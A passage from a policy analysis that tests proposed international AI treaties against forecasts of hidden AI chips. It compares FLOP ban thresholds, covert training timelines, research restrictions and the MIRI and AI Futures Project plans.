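The chip counts in the third column are calculated from the proposals' FLOP limits, assuming 16-bit training at 40% utilisation. None of the proposals gives these counts. The only tolerances they state are the cluster sizes below which an owner needs no inspector or licence.

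A higher ban threshold allows more chips to go unaccounted for, but it also permits larger models. The largest training run with a published estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both proposals with a 10²⁷ FLOP limit would allow a developer to repeat that run with a licence, which they require above 10²⁵ FLOP. Exceeding the licence threshold without a licence would take 3,250 H100e running for 90 days, a hundredth of the chips needed to break the ban in the same time.

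The speed limits mainly give inspectors time to find a hidden cluster. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just below 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would take about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one just below 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take nine and a half months. If the limits apply to whole data centres, they would also force large changes on the industry. xAI's Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100e (5.5% of the end-of-2025 stock), is 110 times over the lower limit and 11 times over the higher one.

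The other four proposals focus on verification methods and don't set a threshold. The six-layer verification scheme, for example, is meant for AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. By the same arithmetic, 3,000 H100e (0.015%) would take about three months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so such a scheme suits a limit near 10²⁵ better than one at 10²⁴.

How many chips a regime would miss depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. Koopmanschap and Barten sort measures for finding hidden chips into eight categories, including satellites, electricity records and protection for whistleblowers. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses six, and *A Narrow Path* uses three. Koopmanschap and Barten found none in the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, although both would track new chips. Unless negotiators added a search, those two agreements would tolerate any omissions from the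 parties' initial declarations.

### The allowance for small owners

Under the MIRI draft, an owner may keep two ordinary eight-chip servers without telling anyone, but must declare a third in the same building. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share work, or are in servers whose connections to each other carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. It doesn't limit the number of small owners. Scher and colleagues don't expect many chips to be left over once inspectors have catalogued all the larger clusters, but they give no figure.

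A violator would need few of these legal sets to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Twenty-one sets of 16 H100s contain enough chips to do it in 90 days, and five contain enough to do it in a year. One set cost about $500,000 in 2025, and 21 cost about $10 million. Linking the sets would be illegal and would lower their efficiency, so a violator would need somewhat more of them.

Scher and colleagues openly accept some of this risk, acknowledging that people could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP on undeclared chips. They chose a limit of 16 chips partly because smaller limits would be even harder to enforce. Even so, 16 is well below 100 chips, the point at which they already expect searching to become quite difficult.

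The limit may also have to fall as algorithms improve. If they kept becoming three times as efficient every year, a set of 16 H100e would have to shrink to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to stay equally harmless. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep the change. Scher and colleagues kept the original thresholds in the version they presented at a conference in 2026.

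### Testing the limits against the forecasts

The table below shows how long hidden chips would take to reach each ban's threshold. It uses the low and high ends of the MIRI forecast (10,000 and 500,000 H100e) and the AI Futures Project's median applied to the end-of-2025 stock.

| Hidden H100e (share of world stock, end of 2025) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
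| 10,000 (0.05%) | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 150,000 (0.75%) | 5 hours | 2 days | 6 months |
| 500,000 (2.5%) | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 2 months |

The MIRI draft fails this test even with 10,000 hidden chips. In 90 days they would complete about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 30 times the ban's threshold. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues also fails, though the hidden chips would take longer to exceed its limit. The two limits of 10²⁷ FLOP hold comfortably at the low end of the range of hidden chips, but not at the middle or the top.

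Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would not in itself be a disaster. Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the size of good models from August 2025. They expected AI at that level to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a buffer against better algorithms. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit by the middle of that year. A covert run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 2025 methods would produce a model no larger than those companies were already selling. Nobody knows how much larger a model would have to be to become dangerous, so Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit.

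They write that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as from their proportion of the total. Judged by absolute number, the forecast range is too wide to support a single answer. A violator with 10,000 H100e would need four years to repeat the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while one with 500,000 would need 29 days.

### MIRI's reply

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute post with the forecast argues that the hidden chips would probably be too few to be a major concern, though it acknowledges this is hard to predict. It reasons that chips break, that the agreement would also stop research into better algorithms, and that the threat of force would deter cheating.

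A simple calculation shows how the first two arguments work together. With 10,000 H100e, a violator can do about a sixteenth of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, while broken chips reduce the computation available. If the first factor improves by *a* each year and a share *f* of the chips fails, the violator's effective capacity after *t* years is

3.1 × 10²⁵ × (a × (1 − f))^t

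and the project catches up when this reaches 5 × 10²⁶. The post guesses that progress in algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI. A third of the rate means about 1.44-fold a year instead of threefold, because three such years multiply to three. The table also uses the earlier guess that a fifth of hidden chips fail each year.

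| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Time to catch up if no chips fail | Time to catch up if a fifth fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold (current rate) | 2.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 1.44-fold (a third of the current rate) | 7.6 years | 19 years |
| 1.25-fold (a fifth of the current rate) | 12.5 years | Never |

At the current rate of research, broken chips delay the violator by only eight months. They matter much more once research slows, and if progress falls below 1.25-fold a year, the hidden stock becomes less dangerous over time. MIRI wants the agreement to last for decades if necessary, so it has to slow research to about a fifth of its present speed, including research inside the covert project. This holds only for the low end of the forecast, because with 500,000 hidden H100e, a violator could match the 2025 run within a month using methods it already knew.

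The draft would ban or closely control research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on faster AI chips and on training spread across many sites. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the code for any run above 10²² FLOP in writing, and the code could use only methods on an approved list. Developers could no longer test a new method at large scale on declared chips. But 10,000 hidden H100e would reach 10²² FLOP in 42 minutes, so a covert project would hardly need declared chips. The post concedes that hidden chips leave this gap.

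### How little computing power algorithmic research needs

The best evidence suggests that discovering new algorithms often doesn't require many chips, so limits on chips may not slow this research by themselves. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 improvements to the main phase of training that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, had used. For each improvement, Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft treaty, went back to the original paper, added up the computation in its experiments where the paper gave enough detail, and estimated the combined speed of the hardware used.

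The table gives four of his examples. The last column shows how long a single H100 at 40% utilisation would take to repeat all the published experiments.

| Improvement | Computation, FLOP | Hardware used, in H100e | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into pieces for the model | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | 6 hours |
| Transformer, used in current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 | 28 hours |
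| FlashAttention, a faster way to do one step of the transformer's work | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 | 18 days |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips | Negligible | 51 | Too few chips to test it |

The largest of these, ZeRO, needed less than 0.0003% of the world stock at the end of 2025. It is in the quarter of the sample whose experiments used almost no computation. Most such improvements give the same mathematical result more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model, though they may need many chips for a short time.

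Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the improvements under a limit of 8 H100s, and also about half under a limit on total computation equal to that of GPT-2, a model from 2019. According to the MIRI post, which uses the same data, about two-thirds of the improvements used less computing speed than 16 H100s, and about two-thirds used less than 10²² FLOP. The draft's chip limits would therefore have blocked only around a third of the improvements, even with perfect enforcement.

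The true requirement is higher than these figures. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and other researchers may have used much more computing power to confirm that a method works in large models. The sample also omits secret work at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have the most chips. But a small group could still make many of the discoveries even if the figures are far too low. If the work on the transformer had used ten times as much computation as the paper reports, one H100 could repeat it in 12 days.

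Counting improvements also doesn't show how much each one contributed, so the third that needed more hardware may account for much more than a third of the progress. One participant in the discussion that the AI Futures Project opened about its plan estimated, without giving a source, that about 90% of progress depends on scale. Both this estimate and Barnett's figures could be right, because a method discovered on a few chips may bring most of its benefit in very large training runs. In that case, a covert project with 10,000 H100e would gain less from new methods than the threefold yearly trend suggests.

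The requirement is also rising. Barnett finds that the speed of the hardware used to develop new improvements grew about 2.1-fold a year (95% interval 1.4 to 2.8), and projects that the median improvement will need about 1,000 H100s in 2028, with 10²⁴ FLOP for those that need significant computation. Limits at that level could slow researchers who have no hidden chips, but would do little to slow a state with 10,000 hidden H100e, which could run ten such experiments at a time and finish each batch in a month. Researchers short of chips might also turn to methods that need fewer of them, the kind most useful to a violator.

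Barnett concludes that limits on computing power are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions. This weakens any plan that relies on chip limits to hold back research. His conclusion is more compatible with the MIRI plan, which restricts research directly, but those restrictions have to work without much help from counting chips.

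### Watching researchers instead of chips

MIRI argues that a research ban could be enforced because few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and cite a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work, and place auditors inside companies that used to do AI research. American nuclear power plants already have two resident government inspectors each. If 50 well-known researchers left for jobs that their government refused to describe, other governments would have good reason to ask questions.

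However, the MIRI post admits that it does not yet have a workable definition of the research it would restrict, or a settled method of verification. The estimate that progress would fall to a third is explicitly a gut feeling. Even if it is right, progress would have to fall further, to a fifth, before a hidden stock stopped becoming more dangerous. The approach also assumes that people do most of the research. Once AI systems can do it, a violator needs fewer experts, and inspectors have to check what every large group of declared chips is working on. MIRI gives this as one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

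The last part of the post's reply is that leaders who fear extinction would demand proof of compliance and threaten sanctions or, in the extreme, the destruction of a violator's AI infrastructure. Such threats could deter cheating, but a government might hesitate to risk a war if its only evidence were a gap in sales records. An attack on declared data centres would also punish a violator without reaching the hidden chips. The threats are least effective on a leader who believes that superintelligence would be safe and would bring victory.

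Some critics have suggested that the international authority run a supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as it thinks a violator might have, so that governments know what a covert project could achieve. The MIRI author is undecided because the shadow project might itself build something dangerous. Its organisers would also have to choose its size, and the forecast range runs from 10,000 to 500,000 H100e.

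### Testing the AI Futures Project's plan

*AI 2040* accepts far more hidden chips than the MIRI limits can. Its covert project has 500,000 H100e, which is 0.25% of the scenario's world stock at the start of 2029 and equal to 2.5% of the real stock at the end of 2025. *AI 2040* estimates that a search would track down 98.5% of existing chips, but Astral Codex Ten doesn't describe this figure as a target that the agreement must meet.

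The plan sets a time limit instead of a limit on missing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, its authors calculate that a state using the hidden 1.5% to train military AI would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and so gain a decisive advantage. The agreement must achieve its aims before then. In the scenario, it begins around 2029 and ends with superintelligence in 2040.

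One objection is that 500,000 H100e could repeat the largest training run with a published compute estimate twelve times in a year. The plan has therefore already failed if a model of that size is too dangerous to build in secret.

The plan's answer is that by 2029 a model of that size would be well behind the frontier. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from 2025, they would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by the start of 2029. In 90 days, the covert project could complete a run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what the leading developers could do two and a half years earlier. It could also keep copies of the models its government had when the agreement began, so it would start by improving on them rather than catching up.

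How fast the covert project could progress depends on how strongly research speed depends on computing power. The monitored projects would have about 200 times as much computing power for research. If progress were proportional to computing power, the covert project would take 200 years to do what they could do in one year at full speed. If progress grew with the square root of computing power, it would take 14 years, and with the cube root, about six. Nobody has established which relationship is closest. The discoveries in Barnett's sample that took little computing power suggest that finding new algorithms may depend on it only weakly, in which case a decade could be too optimistic.

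The plan already holds back improvements in algorithms because they leak more easily than chips. A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion argued that someone could still discover and publish a method efficient enough for modest hardware, and wanted governments to stop researchers from sharing such ideas. One author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and would bring the usual harms of restricting speech, though he was open to stricter rules if governments found a way to reduce these problems.

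Another reply is that large improvements have rarely come from projects with much less computing power than the leaders. The transformer is an important exception. It reduced the computing power needed sevenfold, and its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. Scher and colleagues add that people learn from much less data than current AI systems do, which suggests that far more efficient methods exist. One such discovery could undo several years of the expected delay, and inspectors might get no warning.

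A participant in the same discussion favoured restricting chip supply rather than algorithms, and thought this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Barnett's findings make that doubtful unless the restrictions are very tight. Fewer chips would also reduce the monitored projects' lead over any chips already hidden. If the world stock stayed at 20 million H100e, a covert project with 500,000 would hold 2.5% of it, and the monitored projects would have only about 20 times as much computing power for research.

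The authors' last reply is that inspectors would very likely find a project of this size eventually after the agreement begins, and that by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring equipment would make them confident that none existed. A long project does give weak methods many chances. If inspectors had a 1% chance of finding it each month, they would have a 73% chance over eleven years, but only 11% in the first year. The eleven-year chance could be much lower if the site is one that those methods can't find.

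The plan is most exposed in the mid-2030s, when the monitored projects are to stop at the level of the best human experts and spend years making AI safe. Their lead in ability would stop growing, while the covert project could continue. Billions of monitored AI systems might help governments find the covert project or defend against it, but nobody can test that assumption yet because these systems don't exist.

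The tolerable number of hidden chips also depends on when the agreement starts. One of the plan's authors is much more worried about covert projects if the agreement begins after AI has largely automated programming, because the hidden chips could run capable AI researchers from the first day. The scenario begins one year before that point, and he thinks an earlier start would be safer still.
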